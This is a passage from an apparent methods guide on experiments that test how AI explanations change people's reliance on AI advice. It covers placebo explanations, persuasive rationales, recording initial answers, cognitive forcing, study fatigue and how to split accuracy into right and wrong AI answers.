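|---|---|
| The question alone | The recommendation and explanation together |
| The recommendation only | Adding the explanation |
| The recommendation with a confidence score or stated accuracy | Adding the explanation to that number, if both groups see the number |
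| The recommendation with a random or empty explanation | The content of the explanation, apart from the fact that there is one |
| The recommendation with a more or less persuasive explanation | The way the explanation argues |
| The explanation without the recommendation | Revealing the AI's answer |

If a study can include only one comparison group, it should usually be the recommendation-only condition, because most claims about explanations concern the effect of adding one to a recommendation. The other groups help researchers work out why an explanation had the effect it did.

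These comparisons only work if the groups differ in nothing else, but asking a language model to explain itself in a different style can change its answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o for predictions with explanations in three styles. The three prompts gave the same prediction for 56 of 58 people in one dataset and 55 of 58 students in another. The researchers used only these cases. If they had kept the others, some groups would have received better advice, as well as advice that was worded differently.

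*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an even stricter design, in which the judges are language models. In each of 19 tasks, a user wants a restaurant that meets several criteria, and an assistant recommends one. The recommended restaurant meets every criterion in one version and fails exactly one in the other. The researchers vary only the displayed reasoning trace and the labels on the evidence. The customer reviews shown to the judge always include the one that reveals the failure, so missing information can't explain why a judge misses the error.

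If every question has a right and a wrong version, the two are equally difficult, but the wrong versions use planted errors, which may be unlike a model's real mistakes.

### Confidence scores and statements of accuracy

Researchers often show a number next to the recommendation. A confidence score changes from question to question, so it can help people see which answers are doubtful. Explanations can struggle to improve on this baseline, as they did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. A statement of overall accuracy, such as "this AI is right 87% of the time", is the same for every question. People can use it to judge how much to rely on the AI in general, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

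In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, participants decided whether reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a simple classifier that was right 87% of the time. People who saw only its predictions accepted 64.4% of them. When the display also stated the classifier's true accuracy, acceptance rose to 79.6%.

Lai and Tan then gave other groups the same predictions with false accuracy figures. People accepted 78.6% of the predictions when told the AI was right about 70% of the time, 76.9% when told 60%, and 74.5% when told 50%.

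When there are two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time is no better than guessing, so people should have ignored it. But those who had information about its accuracy followed it about ten percentage points more often than those who had none.

Adding that 50% "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered acceptance to 66.8%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no accuracy figure. So some people probably hadn't understood the percentage, or hadn't thought about it. They may have taken a technical-looking number as a sign of a serious system.

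A statement of the AI's accuracy is therefore itself a treatment. If the group with explanations sees the statement and the recommendation-only group doesn't, the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the statement. The safest choice is to show the same statement to every group that gets AI advice, or to none of them.

### Explanations that carry no information

If a meaningless number can make people follow an AI more, perhaps a meaningless explanation can too. In 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz described an experiment on empty reasons, in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. The reason "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was larger. The psychologists called such empty reasons "placebic".

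In a study of AI advice, an empty explanation serves as a placebo. Comparing it with a real explanation separates the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of being given any explanation at all.

Lai and Tan included a group of this type in 2019. One group saw the AI's prediction with its ten most influential words highlighted in shades of blue. Another saw ten highlighted words picked at random. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

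| What people saw with the prediction | Acceptance on right answers | Acceptance on wrong answers | Acceptance gap (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 60.0% | 5.1 | 61.9% |
| Random highlights | 74.5% | 65.9% | 8.6 | 69.3% |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 75.5% | 69.8% | 5.7 | 69.7% |
| Real highlights | 79.4% | 74.1% | 5.3 | 72.5% |
| Stated accuracy of 87% | 81.1% | 69.8% | 11.3 | 74.6% |

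Highlighting random words raised overall acceptance from 64.4% to 73.4%, and the real highlights raised it to 78.7%. Random highlights therefore produced nearly two thirds of the increase that real ones did.

The random highlights also raised accuracy by 7.4 points, a gain that would look impressive for a new explanation method. The AI was so much more accurate than the people that following it more often was enough to raise their scores.

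Overall, people accepted the AI's recommendations more often with the real highlights than with the random ones (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan conclude that people got valuable information from the real highlights beyond "the placebo effect". But the increase in acceptance was larger when the AI was wrong (8.2 points) than when it was right (4.9 points). This suggests that the highlights' content made people more willing to follow the AI, and there is no sign that it helped them notice its errors.

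Random highlights had a wider acceptance gap than real ones, but this doesn't show that they are better. Only about 200 of the 1,600 decisions in each group involved a wrong prediction, so chance could change the difference between two groups' gaps by nine points or more.

Other groups saw an explanation without the AI's answer, which was possible because the highlights showed which words mattered but not which answer they supported. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for those who saw ten words highlighted in a single colour and 57.6% for those who saw the shaded version. Both improvements were statistically significant, so the real highlights contained information people could use.

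Even that small gain may have come from the training. Each participant first saw three practice reviews with the correct answers. One noticed that the fake review had many highlighted uses of "my" and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might have been useless without those practice reviews.

This is one old experiment with a simple classifier, on a task people can barely do unaided, so the placebo effect may not account for two thirds of the effect of other explanations. But the experiment shows that researchers who see acceptance rise after adding an explanation can't assume that people were responding to its content.

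Later evidence on placebic explanations is more limited, at least on how they affect people's decisions. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a nutrition recommender on 30 people and found that empty explanations could produce levels of trust similar to real ones. The study was small and measured what people said about the system, which often doesn't match what they do.

Explanations can also reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports a study of software agents that choose actions based on stored beliefs, goals and plans. People trusted the agents less when given full explanations of their behaviour than when given no explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, perhaps because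 the explanations told them things they already knew.

Writing an empty explanation for a language model's answer is harder than highlighting random words. People expect highlights to look a bit odd, but they will notice at once if a rationale is about a different question. A better option is a fluent paragraph of the usual length that restates the question and answer and says the model considered the relevant information, but gives no reason to believe the answer. A few pilot participants can confirm that it looks normal.

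If judges notice that the placebo text is empty, they may become suspicious and reject more answers. The real explanation would then look good only because the placebo lowered acceptance. Researchers can check for this by adding a group that sees only the recommendation and measuring whether the empty text raised or lowered acceptance relative to it.

### Making the explanation more or less persuasive

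Researchers can easily use a language model to write several explanations for the same answer, varying the style of argument while keeping the recommendation fixed. If people accept more wrong answers when the explanation is written more persuasively, the wording is affecting their judgment independently of whether the answer is correct.

Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people and two tasks. Half judged whether someone in the census had a high income, and half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. GPT-4o was right on roughly three quarters of the census cases and two thirds of the student cases. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right. They saw the cases in one of four formats:

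- **Prediction alone:** the AI's answer with no explanation.
- **Neutral:** a plainly worded rationale.
- **Mildly persuasive:** a rationale written "using a persuasive style".
- **Extremely persuasive:** a rationale written to be as convincing as possible.

The three types of rationale were similar in length and reading difficulty. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that more persuasion would make people follow the AI more often and would lower their accuracy.

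The format affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but not in the predicted order. People relied on the AI significantly more with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was close to significant with mildly persuasive explanations and smaller with extremely persuasive ones. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats (p = 0.44), and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

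The extreme rationales may have sounded like advertising. They contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the condition therefore varied more than persuasiveness. People also took much longer to answer after reading them. So the experiment doesn't show that people are immune to skilful persuasion, since a better-written, less exaggerated argument might have persuaded them.

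People followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate, which seems odd at first. If an AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises acceptance by ten points on right and wrong answers alike, accuracy should rise by 7 − 3 = 4 points. For accuracy to stay the same, acceptance would have to rise more than twice as much on the wrong answers as on the right ones.

Marusich and colleagues looked for this pattern afterwards and found something like it. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI noticeably more when it was right. In the explanation groups, much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong, so people seemed less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

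This is suggestive, but the split by AI correctness was exploratory, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Flat accuracy isn't conclusive either. With 80 people per format across the two tasks, chance could move the difference in accuracy between two formats by three points or more. If acceptance of right and wrong recommendations rose equally by five points, accuracy would rise by only two points, which the study could easily miss. Testing whether explanations mainly increase acceptance of wrong answers requires a new experiment that registers this as its main prediction.

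Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw persuasive explanations (22.5% for mild persuasion and 23.8% for extreme persuasion) than when they saw the prediction alone (30.0%) or neutral explanations (31.2%), but these differences weren't statistically significant.

The comparison with the prediction alone is also harder to interpret because the explanation groups had to wait before answering. To encourage reading, the software displayed each explanation word by word and showed the answer buttons only when it was complete. People who saw only the prediction could answer at once. The explanation groups may have used the wait to look at the case or to get used to the AI's answer. A group that watched uninformative text of the same length appear at the same speed would have separated the effect of the wait from the effect of the explanation.

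### A field experiment with and without reasons

The experiments on census records, hotel reviews and student grades used online workers, who had little at stake. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues made the comparison in a real selection process. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. Participants decided which of 48 submissions to a 2024 global health challenge should go through to the next stage.

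The 228 evaluators were 72 experts with ties to MIT Solve and 156 volunteers from its wider community. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the submission, or the same recommendation with a written rationale. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions.

In this early version of the paper, evaluators with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a submission than those without it. When the AI based its recommendation on objective criteria, giving reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed it. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. That makes sense, because evaluators can check an objective claim against the submission but have much less to check a subjective one against. Experts and non-experts reacted in much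 the same way.

The researchers have since revised their account of how good the decisions were. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) found that both AI groups did better than people working alone, and that reasons brought no further improvement. The latest abstract, published by the innovation research group TECHNIS for a talk in November 2026, compares the decisions with those of independent experts. By that standard, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons.

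The two versions' results differ on whether AI with reasons beats no AI. In both, people followed the AI more when it gave reasons than when it didn't, with no gain in quality. This second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

The latest version also shows that the extra compliance was especially likely when the recommendation was to reject, which substantially increased the number of false negatives. Wright (2026) explains in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that these were submissions the evaluators rejected but the expert panel thought should have advanced. Such mistakes are hard to undo in a first round of screening because nobody looks at the rejected ideas again.

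An overall accuracy score would hide this. People whom the reasons push towards rejection will wrongly reject more good ideas and wrongly pass fewer bad ones, and the two changes can cancel out. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology firm Okoone, describes this pattern in the study.

The same article puts agreement with the AI's recommendations at roughly 75% in both AI groups, and at 54% among evaluators who never saw them. If those figures are right, the extra compliance from giving reasons must have been small on average, even if it was large for rejections. The group without AI also helps in interpreting the 75%, because it shows that people would have agreed with over half of the recommendations without seeing them.

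Lane and colleagues think a persuasive text replaces checking, so people override fewer of the AI's mistakes. The mouse-tracking data from the early version fit this only partly. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override it, particularly if it had given reasons. Reasons may therefore have helped the evaluators who examined them. But evaluators who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more, and the click data can't establish whether the doubt or the clicking came first.

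It is also hard to call any of these decisions wrong, because nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded. The study instead compared decisions with the opinion of a panel of experts. It shows that reasons moved evaluators away from the experts on some submissions, but how well it measures error depends on how good the experts' judgment was.

### What pooled results show

A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which pooled experiments on AI that explains its predictions, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. People did better with the AI's predictions and explanations than they did alone, but no better than people who saw the predictions without explanations. A reader who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that explanations work. Marusich and colleagues consider their results consistent with this meta-analysis, even though they tested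 explanations from a language model and it covered older ones based on features and rules.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues points in a similar direction. It compared the performance of people using AI with that of the better of the person and the AI alone, and explanations made no significant difference on that measure. This finding comes from comparing experiments with explanations to experiments without them, which is weaker evidence than comparing randomised groups within one experiment. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains, but those were gains over people working alone.

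Pooled accuracy, like accuracy in a single study, can hide losses when the AI is wrong, because gains when it is right can cancel them out. It can also hide differences between tasks, since explanations may help in some and hurt in others.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) adds another comparison, in which people aren't shown the AI's answer. The person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers compared this with 16 conditions from earlier experiments in which people had seen AI advice with explanations, including experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Lai and Tan. The 16 conditions covered 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people.

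Deciding separately was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. For the expert dermatologists in one dataset, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy, but deciding separately raised it by three percentage points. The comparison isn't quite even, because deciding separately requires a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

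## Recording what judges think before and after they see the AI's answer

When a judge's final answer matches the AI's, the AI may have persuaded the judge, or the judge may have already held that view. Researchers can tell these apart by asking for the judge's own answer, called the initial answer, before showing the AI's.

Suppose 100 judges see a wrong recommendation on a two-option question, 60 of them end up agreeing with it, and nobody switches away from the AI's answer. If 50 judges had chosen that answer before seeing the recommendation, the AI persuaded 10 of the 50 who disagreed. If only 20 had chosen it, the AI persuaded 40 of the 80 who disagreed, which is a much larger share. A study that recorded only final answers would report 60% acceptance in both cases.

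Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. When the two answers are the same, nobody can tell which one the person followed.

With two options, a disagreement can end in four ways:

| Initial answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Error resisted |
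| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correction missed |

A study can measure the average effect of an explanation without recording initial answers. If people are randomly assigned to see the explanation or not, each group will contain about the same share of people who already agreed with the AI, so they won't bias the comparison between groups. Initial answers show whose minds changed. They let researchers compare people who started from the same position, which is safe because each person took that position before seeing the explanation. Sorting people by something measured afterwards, such as their trust in the AI, is riskier because the explanation may have affected it.

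### What the medical students believed before and after

Khanna and colleagues collected more than a single initial answer from their medical students, who were in the clinical years of their training at a large Chinese teaching hospital. The students first answered ten multiple-choice questions, averaging 61.7%, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

Each student worked through 15 short cases, making 3,855 decisions in all. Every case described a patient and offered five possible treatments, and the student did three things:

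1. They divided 100 percentage points among the five options, according to how likely each was to be correct.
2. They predicted how much more certain they would be after seeing the AI's advice.
3. They saw the advice and divided the 100 points again.

The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the 817 exam questions the researchers drew the cases from. Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. Some students in each half also got a written explanation.

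The researchers paid students for each set of probabilities using a quadratic scoring rule. The payment in yuan was 2 − Σ(*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the student gave an option, *x* is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and the sum runs over all five options. Under this rule, students maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe. A student who is 70% sure of one drug and 30% sure of another can expect 1.58 yuan for saying so, but 1.40 for claiming to be certain of the first.

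Probabilities can also reveal changes that a single answer would not show. For example, the AI's advice might lower a student's confidence in the right drug from 90% to 55% without changing their answer.

"Accuracy" in this study therefore means the average probability students assigned to the correct option. The table shows accuracy after students saw the advice. A student's initial answer counts as right if they gave the correct option the highest probability.

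| Initial answer | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier version of the paper, gives headline figures of +4.3 and −4.6 points in its abstract. But its results table has +6.3 and −4.9, the same as the December 2025 version, so those are the figures to use. A regression that adjusts for differences between students gives +6.0 and −4.4.

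The lower rows show why it was useful to record initial answers. When the AI was wrong, explanations did most of their harm to students who had started with the right answer. The averages imply that students started with the right answer in only about three in ten of these decisions. In the others, students had little accuracy to lose because most were already wrong before they saw the advice.

They also show that the wrong recommendation itself lowered students' confidence in the right answer more than the explanation did. According to the earlier version, students who started with the right answer on these cases had put an average of 79.9% on it. A wrong recommendation with no explanation cut that by 44 points to 35.7%, and adding the explanation cut it by another 14 points to 21.3%.

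When the AI gave a single recommendation, explanations lowered accuracy on the cases it got wrong by 3.1 points (from 10.4% to 7.3%), which could be due to chance. When it gave probabilities, explanations lowered accuracy on those cases by 6.6 points (from 18.2% to 11.6%). Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating uncertainty makes explanations more harmful, perhaps because a convincing explanation makes "70% likely" feel certain.

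That conclusion is too strong. The standard errors of the two effects are 2.1 and 2.4 points, so a difference of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities with an explanation (11.6%) also did slightly better on the AI's errors than students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation (10.4%). The probabilities seem to have helped, and the explanation took away much of the benefit. Part of the benefit may have come from seeing a second option, because it was sometimes the right one.

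Khanna and colleagues also report that explanations did the most harm, 12.4 points, to students who were good at the task but unsure of themselves. But in their regression for cases where the AI was wrong, none of the differences between types of student in the effect of explanations was statistically significant, so this is an interesting idea for another study.

### Why would an explanation make a wrong answer more convincing?

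Khanna and colleagues blame the fluency of AI explanations. A language model writes its explanation to fit whatever answer it has chosen, so the text reads just as well when the answer is wrong. Readers still treat good reasoning as a sign of a correct answer, which is often sensible when the explanation comes from a person. The researchers cite an experiment by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which explanations helped correct answers spread from person to person more than wrong ones, mainly because people gave richer explanations when they were right.

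Their mathematical model starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Take a student who gives a drug a 30% chance of being correct. An AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends it. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the other four options, the student should now believe in the drug with probability:

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 / 4) = 82%

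In the model, an explanation multiplies the 0.73 in this formula by a persuasiveness weight, exp(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. With a weight of 2, the student's belief rises to 90% instead of 82%. The weight is the same for right and wrong explanations because they seem equally good.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think the AI was to change their mind as much as the real students did. With explanations, this implied accuracy was 88.2% when the AI was right and 79.2% when it was wrong. The first figure was already 83.9% without explanations, so explanations added only about four points to it, although Khanna and colleagues stress that it is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. The instructions also told students only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%,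 and an estimate in the 80s is consistent with that.

The bigger weakness is that the researchers didn't measure fluency. The model assumes that right and wrong explanations seem equally good, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate the explanations and didn't vary their quality. The results show that explanations led people to give more weight to both right and wrong recommendations, which several other accounts also predict.

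*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people take an explanation as a general sign that the AI is competent. If so, an explanation can persuade people even if it isn't fluent and they hardly read it. Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment fits this well, since even random highlights made people accept more predictions.

Before seeing the AI's advice on each case, medical students in the explanation groups expected to learn slightly more from it than students who got no explanations. On a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the AI will settle the question), they averaged 0.815 on cases where the AI turned out to be right, compared with 0.782 for students without explanations. On the other cases, the averages were 0.773 and 0.746, a difference that could be chance. The students hadn't yet read the explanation for that case, so its fluency can't have raised their expectations,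 but the fluency of earlier explanations might have. Looking only at each student's first case would help settle this, because they hadn't read any explanations yet.

The mere presence of an explanation can't fully account for why people accept wrong recommendations either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot in which 121 people decided whether to lend money to 12 applicants. The AI was wrong about four of the applicants. Some people saw only its recommendation, some also saw how much weight it gave to factors such as income, and some saw the profit or loss it predicted for each choice. Those who saw predicted profits and losses followed the AI more than the other two groups did, especially when it was wrong. If people took every kind of explanation as an equally good sign of competence,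 the list of factors should have had much the same effect. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary.

A third possibility is that people don't engage with explanations because checking them is hard work. By itself, this would explain why explanations fail to help, but not why they make people follow the AI more, since text that people ignore completely should have no effect. Buçinca and colleagues therefore combine it with the idea about competence, because people who don't examine an explanation can still notice that there is one.

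### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues tested this with "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

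Each participant answered two blocks of questions, with a different, randomly chosen design in each. In one design, people worked without the AI. In two others, they immediately saw the AI's suggestions, along with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour, and one of these also warned them when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people had to either click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it, with the option to change their answer afterwards.

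These are the results for finding the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI and explanation at once | AI and explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut overreliance by 16 points, which is good evidence that a lack of thought was part of the problem. Even with it, people did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

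It is less clear that forcing made people study the explanations. Accuracy on the AI's errors rose by 19 points, but overall accuracy barely moved. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, so people must have done about five points worse on those. People who were checking the explanations should have rejected more wrong suggestions without rejecting so many right ones. The pattern looks more like people giving more weight to their own opinions.

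The experiment also had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the overreliance or whether forcing would have worked as well without them.

Fluency, apparent competence and lack of engagement could all lead people to accept wrong recommendations. To separate these causes, a researcher could show people the same wrong recommendation with a fluent explanation, a clumsy one that makes the same points, or a fluent paragraph that gives no reasons. If fluency matters most, the clumsy version should persuade fewer people. If people only register that there is an explanation, all three should persuade about the same number. In a study by Marusich and colleagues, persuasive explanations didn't make people follow the AI more than plain ones did, which is weak evidence against the fluency account.

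### Did trust cause the harmful switches?

Another experiment tried to trace how explanations affect people's answers through what they think of the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They compared people's answers before and after the AI's advice to count harmful and helpful switches. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI, calculated with SHAP. The AI was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the data about the cars so that it was right only half the time.

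After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model linking these ratings to the switches. They found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and that transparency had opposing links to harmful switches:

| Link between perceived transparency and harmful switches | Size (standardised) |
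|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

According to the paper, transparency helps people spot bad advice, but it also makes them trust the AI and leave the responsibility to it, and this outweighs the benefit.

This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The experiment randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent or trustworthy. The negative direct link means that among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, but they may also have differed from the others in many other ways. Participants also rated the AI after making their decisions. Someone who had just followed the AI on several cars might well call it competent as a result, in which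 case the switching caused the trust.

The study randomised only whether people saw explanations. The reported correlations imply that those who saw them made about 0.3 more harmful switches each over the 12 cars, a difference that could be due to chance. Their trust in the AI wasn't detectably higher either. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations reduce harmful switches directly or that they increase them through trust, though it can be read as showing both.

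The raw counts of switches can't show on their own whether bad advice was more persuasive than good advice, because people can only make a harmful switch if they start out right. People made an average of 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones. Equally persuasive good and bad advice would produce this ratio if people's initial answers were right about 62% of the time.

### Answering first can change the final answer

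Asking judges for an initial answer lets researchers measure how much the AI persuades them, but it may also make them harder to persuade. It was one of three cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues used to reduce persuasion. They found no significant differences between the three, so their results don't show how much answering first reduces persuasion by itself.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, directly tested the effect of the order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave a yes or no and a confidence score for each finding, without an explanation. One group saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other group made provisional diagnoses before clicking a button to see the AI's output, and could then revise their diagnoses.

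Participants who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with their diagnosis, they rarely revised it and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful.

They didn't take any longer, which makes it less likely that answering first had made them think harder and more likely that they were sticking to what they had already said. The form they filled in may be part of the reason. It started with "no" for every finding, and only about 7% of the findings were present, so accepting a correction meant going back to something they might have barely considered.

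The evidence from other studies is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other researchers found no difference between the two orders, either in how far the AI's answer pulled people towards it or in their performance. Green and Chen found that answering first improved predictions slightly. Both experiments used lay participants, who may have been less invested in their first answer than the professional radiologists were. But there were only 19 radiologists, so it is hard to be sure that expertise explains the difference.

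If everyone in a study answers before seeing the AI's answer, comparing the groups is still fair, but the result applies only to people who have already committed to an answer. All of the medical students had to put numbers on their beliefs before they saw any advice, so explanations might have a larger effect on students who see the AI's answer straight away. The effect could also be smaller for those students, because predicting how much the AI would help may have made the students in the study pay more attention to it than usual.

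The best solution is to have some judges answer both before and after seeing the AI's answer, have others answer only after, and show explanations to some judges in each set. If explanations have the same effect on both sets, asking for initial answers probably didn't distort the results. If the researcher can't run all four groups, a group that answers without AI can partly replace the initial answers, although it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

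Guo and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which people answer all the questions alone and then answer them again with the AI. The delay might make people less attached to their first answers. But they will remember some of the questions, and they may do better the second time because they have had more time to think.

In a checkability study, asking school graduates to solve an engineering entrance exam before they judge the AI's solutions would mostly produce guesses. A researcher could instead have them judge each AI answer without its explanation, then show the explanation and have them judge the answer again. This shows which judgments the explanation changed. But judges may commit to their first judgment before they see the explanation, so the study should also include a group that sees the answer and explanation together and judges only once.

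### Long studies may produce more overreliance

Collecting initial answers also makes a study longer, since judges must answer every question at least twice. Many experiments are already long. For example, the people who judged book and beer reviews for Bansal and colleagues did 50 each.

In 2023, Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked whether long studies might create some of the overreliance that researchers find in them. Their 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and half of the conditions added highlighted words as an explanation. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the 1994 census experiment.)

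The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong suggestion in each, and shuffled both the blocks and the biographies within them. This let them measure overreliance ten times during the study, whereas most experiments report only one average.

Overreliance grew as the study went on. Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. People were evidently putting in less effort, although some of the speed may have come from practice.

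Besides fatigue, another possible reason is that people learned to trust the AI because it was right four times out of five, which would happen outside experiments too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had some participants do one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. If fatigue was the cause, these participants should have overrelied less.

Splitting the work into separate sessions didn't reduce overreliance, but the comparison was inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between one sitting and ten when they compared each person's average, but people with separate sessions overrelied more when they analysed the trend across blocks. Overreliance fell slightly over time only among people who had separate sessions and no explanations. Each condition had only about a dozen people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced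 this pattern. The separate sessions may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were.

Researchers can reduce the effects of this trend without knowing its cause. Spreading the AI's errors evenly through the study and shuffling the questions for each judge stops judges' tiredness or trust near the end from distorting the results for particular questions. Using more judges for less time also helps. Fifty judges who answer 10 questions each make as many decisions as ten judges who answer 50, but the fifty never reach the later blocks, where overreliance was highest.

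## Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Most papers report their judges' performance as overall accuracy, which depends partly on how many of the AI's answers were right. Researchers usually set that number when they choose the questions.

### What overall accuracy is made of

In a checkability study, a ruling is correct if the judge accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If *p* is the share of right answers, then:

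accuracy = *p* × (acceptance on right answers) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − acceptance on wrong answers)

Suppose judges accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the judges' accuracy is 65%. If 90% are right, it is 77%, and if 20% are right, it is 56%. The judges behave the same way each time, so accuracy figures from two studies aren't comparable unless the studies have the same share of right answers.

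When *p* is one half, accuracy is 50% plus half the acceptance gap, so accuracy and the gap always rank output formats in the same order. At other values of *p*, the rankings can differ. For example, when 90% of answers are right, a format that leads judges to accept 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones produces 86.5% accuracy. This is higher than the 77% accuracy of the judges above, even though the gap is only 5 points instead of 30.

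The formula also works for decision studies with two options. With more options, rejecting a wrong recommendation doesn't guarantee a right answer, so the last term has to be the judge's actual accuracy when the AI is wrong.

### When an explanation does more good than harm

An explanation can change accuracy by one amount when the AI is right and by another when it is wrong. Its net effect is the weighted sum of the two:

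net effect = *p* × (effect when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (effect when the AI is wrong)

For the medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the two effects were +6.3 and −4.9 percentage points. The students spread probabilities over five drugs and didn't accept or reject anything, but that makes no difference here, because any average over all the cases splits up in the same way. The net effect is 6.3*p* − 4.9(1 − *p*), or 11.2*p* − 4.9:

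| Share of right answers | Net effect of the explanation (points) |
|---|---|
| 90% | +5.2 |
| 73% (as in the study) | +3.3 |
| 50% | +0.7 |
| 44% | 0 |
| 30% | −1.5 |

So the same explanations would help on average if the AI were right more than about 44% of the time, and hurt if it were right less often.

When combining the effects of explanations on right and wrong answers, it is easy to forget to weight each effect by how often those answers occur. Khanna and colleagues write that a gain of 3.3 points is only 52% of the best possible outcome, which matches 3.3 divided by 6.3, the gain in points when the AI was right. But the AI was right on only 73% of the cases, so even a perfect system that showed explanations only with right answers would raise overall accuracy by 0.73 × 6.3, or 4.6 points. Showing explanations every time achieves 72% of that gain.

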